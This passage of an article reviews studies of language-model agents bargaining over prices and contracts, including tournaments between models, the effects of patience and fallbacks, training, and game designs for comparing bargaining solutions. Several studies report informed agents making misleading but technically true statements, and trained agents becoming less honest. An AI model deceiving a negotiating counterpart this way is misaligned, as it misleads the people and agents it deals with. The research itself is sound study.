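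| Only the buyer | 0.13 to 0.18 above | Seller |
| Neither agent | from 0.03 below to 0.10 above | Depends on the model |

In the rice example, a price 0.21 below the midpoint would be $1.29, which gives the buyer 71 cents of the dollar. The uninformed agent got the larger share in every model, although theory predicts that the informed agent can take most of the gain. One sentence in the paper's description of the conditions swaps the informed and uninformed sides, which would reverse this finding if it were correct, but the paper's results, worked example and honesty ratings all use the reading given here.

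According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the uninformed agents held to ambitious prices and the informed agents conceded towards those prices. The informed agents tried to exploit what they knew, but misleading the other side did not get them a better price. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without misleading. When only one side was informed, the informed agents' average rating was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model.

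The agents reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time, but the design made this easy. For rice, the seller's reservation price was always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3, so both could always accept $2.10. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that some worthwhile trades must fail applies only when the two ranges overlap.

### Does the stronger model take more?

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which each of five models played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. An experiment in which a model negotiates only with itself cannot show how agents divide gains in unequal negotiations. The tournament's 15,000 negotiations covered 600 products, and neither agent knew the other's reservation price. For 400 of the products, there was a price that benefited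 both agents.

OpenAI's o3 got the largest average share of the gain in both roles, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in both, with 45% and 73%. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed, in an order that depended on the role. Sellers had an advantage because they posted the first price, so a model's share as a buyer is not comparable with its share as a seller. Shares also varied widely within each role. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 12% of the gain when it bought from o3, while o3 kept 62% when it bought from DeepSeek-V3.

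As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller, so it still reached agreement in 96% of the negotiations where a deal was worthwhile. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but still made the fewest deals, and it got the smallest share of the gains.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, separated an agent's effect on total profit from its effect on how that profit is divided. In their experiment, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two agents negotiate a quantity, which determines their expected total profit, and a payment, which divides it. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds.

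The study covered 9,840 negotiations between nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When the models played against themselves, the providers' flagship models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible total, before any cost of delay, compared with 96.4% for the middle tier and 91.0% for the lowest. The lowest-tier models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the flagships never did. Almost all of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that do not reason at length before answering.

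The division depended more on the provider. When models played against themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu also paired the three providers' flagship models with each other in 1,440 negotiations. The table shows each model's average share against the other two. The figure for Qwen3-Max as a buyer follows from the shares the study reports for its opponents.

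| Model | As buyer | As seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% | 44% |

Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better. GPT-5.2 got 65% when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it, an average of about 59%. Liang and Xu also cite Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings and the more capable agents got better prices.

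Liang and Xu conclude that capability does not reliably predict who gets more when the agents come from different providers, but their evidence is mixed. They rank models by each provider's own product tiers, so their ranking does not show which of the three flagships is most capable. Gemini 3 Pro did best against the other flagships and also had the highest total of all nine models when playing against itself. But general ability cannot easily explain why Qwen3-Max got more than GPT-5.2 as a buyer and much less as a seller. A company would need to test a model in the role it will play and against the models it will negotiate with.

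### Does a stronger position help?

Liang and Xu varied the agents' patience, one source of bargaining power, and gave both agents' discount factors in each prompt. As in Rubinstein's model, the more patient agent should get more.

| Buyer's factor, seller's factor | Buyer's share in theory | Average share of model buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

The models gave the more patient agent a larger share, as they should, but stayed much closer to an equal split. This result helps distinguish between targets. The ordinary Nash solution gives each agent half regardless of the discount factors, while a Nash solution weighted by patience gives almost everything to the patient agent. On average, the models' divisions fell between the two.

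Patience affected the division of gains far more than the other three factors in Liang and Xu's main statistical analysis. It accounted for 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that the four factors explained. But together the four factors explained only about 15% of the total variation, so patience alone would not let us predict a particular deal accurately.

The discount factor was also just a number in the prompt. An agent's owner may lose little from a few more rounds of messages, yet can tell the agent to bargain as if delay greatly reduced the value of a deal, or barely reduced it. Liang and Xu recommend that companies choose this setting strategically. In their experiment, however, each agent was sure of the other's discount factor. If owners could announce their own, both would have a reason to claim great patience, so neither agent would have much reason to believe the other.

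The evidence on fallbacks is weaker. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied the sale of a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. In the basic version, each model negotiated with itself 100 times. Human pairs settled at a median price of $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

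The researchers then changed the prompts so that one side had a strong or weak alternative to the deal. In theory, a better alternative should raise an agent's share. If the seller had another offer of $231,000, for example, the midpoint would rise from $230,000 to $233,000. The table shows the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the agents also had details about the house and its neighbourhood.

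| Who is strong or weak | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

For three of the four models, the seller's strength made no difference to the median price. With the fourth, o4-mini, weak sellers got $8,700 more than strong ones. Strong buyers got a lower price than weak buyers only with GPT-4.1-mini. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models made little use of their leverage.

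Each of these scenarios changed both the fallback and the time pressure, so the study cannot separate their effects. All four models are small or early ones that OpenAI has since replaced. The newer models in Liang and Xu's study clearly responded to one kind of leverage, but both agents had a fallback of zero in every negotiation.

We know little about whether a better fallback gets a current model a larger share, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery prices do not settle the question. A seller who could get more for its rice on the open market has a better fallback, and informed agents traded close to the midpoint on average. That average does not show that prices rose with the seller's fallback. If the agents had always traded rice at $2.10, their prices would have been above the midpoint about as often and as far as below it, and the average difference from the midpoint would still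 have been close to zero.

### What does training change?

Models can learn to take more of the gains, but the agreements they reach can get worse. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then trained the models against GPT-4.1 using *reinforcement learning*, which makes behavior more likely if it earns a high score.

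Imitation made the models more demanding. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the smaller model raised its share of the gain from 22% to 41%. But the larger model, as a seller, went from agreeing to 97% of worthwhile deals to 49%. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes, lowering the smaller model's share as a buyer to 20% and raising the larger model's deal rate as a seller to 99%.

Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the scoring. A model earned nothing for its share of the gain if it walked away or accepted a deal that lost money, so for this part of the score, walking away was never better than accepting even a bad deal. The smaller model became worse at refusing bad deals. As a seller facing o3-mini, it made a deal in 6.5% of the cases where no price could benefit both sides, up from 0.25% after imitation.

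Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own share of the gain. A trained buyer that knew both reservation prices lowered the average price by 45% of the total gain. A trained seller with the same advantage raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. In the 47% case, the average price was higher than the untrained buyer's reservation price, so that buyer lost money on average. The trained agents' honesty ratings also fell, although the training did not reward deception directly.

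When the same trained model played both sides, prices mostly shifted in the seller's favor instead of converging on the midpoint. The agents also made fewer deals, and so lost up to 14% of the available gain when only one side was informed. Each agent had learned to ask for more, which helps only if the other concedes.

A designer can instead build in a target solution. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained a *diffusion model* to propose payoffs close to the Nash solution. A diffusion model starts from random numbers and refines them in steps. This one is not a language model and does not negotiate. Its inputs describe each agent's disagreement payoff, resources and priorities. In the last steps, a correction pushes the proposed payoffs above the disagreement point and towards the largest product of gains.

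Every proposal in the tests was individually rational. On a scale where the exact Nash solution scores 100%, the proposals scored 99% on artificial problems, but 89% and 54% on two collections of human negotiations. A mediator that does not know the whole frontier could use such a model. The agents would still have to agree on the Nash solution as their target, and the mediator would need accurate information about their fallbacks and priorities.

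### Experiments beyond price

We can tell the targets apart only in games where they select different outcomes. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) constructed such cases for people and language models to judge in *Intuitions of Compromise*. In one, a health department chooses between proposals that lower the cost of a medical visit for three equal groups. One proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum, $203 against $153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

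People strongly preferred the proposals with the larger product, and the models' judgments differed from theirs in important ways. But the models were choosing a compromise for others and had nothing at stake themselves. The study also shows that an experiment can easily miss the difference between maximizing the sum and maximizing the product. When every saving was 1, 51 or 101, the two rules selected different proposals in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios (0.8%). With random savings between 1 and 101, they selected different proposals about 17% of the time.

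*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, scores models' joint choices by the sum of the payoffs, the payoff of the worse-off agent and the Nash product. In some versions, the model receives a message that the other party will pay it a "substantial monetary transfer" for choosing a certain action. The model decides only which action to take, so these versions do not measure what payment it would offer or demand. When different models played together, the ones that cooperated best with copies of themselves lost the most.

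*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can set their own payments. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of colored squares, and moving onto a square uses up a chip of its color. Red starts with red chips, Blue starts with blue chips, and each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points and another 5 for every chip it has left. On half of the 80 boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips. In one version, the players can sign a contract that transfers up to 20 points from one to the other if a player reaches the goal.

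Suppose Red has a direct path on its own color. Without cooperation, Red gets 70 points and Blue gets none. If Red helps Blue, they can get 140 in total. Equal scores of 70 each would leave Red no better off than if it had refused. Equal gains would give Red 105 and Blue 35, which the players could reach by combining the contract with uneven trades of chips. The game therefore distinguishes equal scores from equal gains, but not the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and coco targets from one another. Those four all give equal gains here because points can pass from one player to the other without loss.

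Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each playing against itself. Without contracts, no model got both players above what they could have earned alone on the unequal boards. Contracts improved cooperation, but on these boards they mainly helped the weaker player. The study measured how unequal the scores were and whether both players had gained, but did not compare the results with any bargaining solution. Its inequality measure is lowest when both players score 70 points, which Red has no reason to accept.

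No published experiment yet seems to have had language models bargain while one can destroy part of the other's payoff. Researchers could use the vendors game for this. Even without payments, the game would distinguish the Nash solution from the egalitarian one. Researchers could also allow payments and let Agent 2 destroy $40 of Agent 1's earnings at no cost to itself. This option would lower Agent 2's payment under the coco value but not under the ROSE value.
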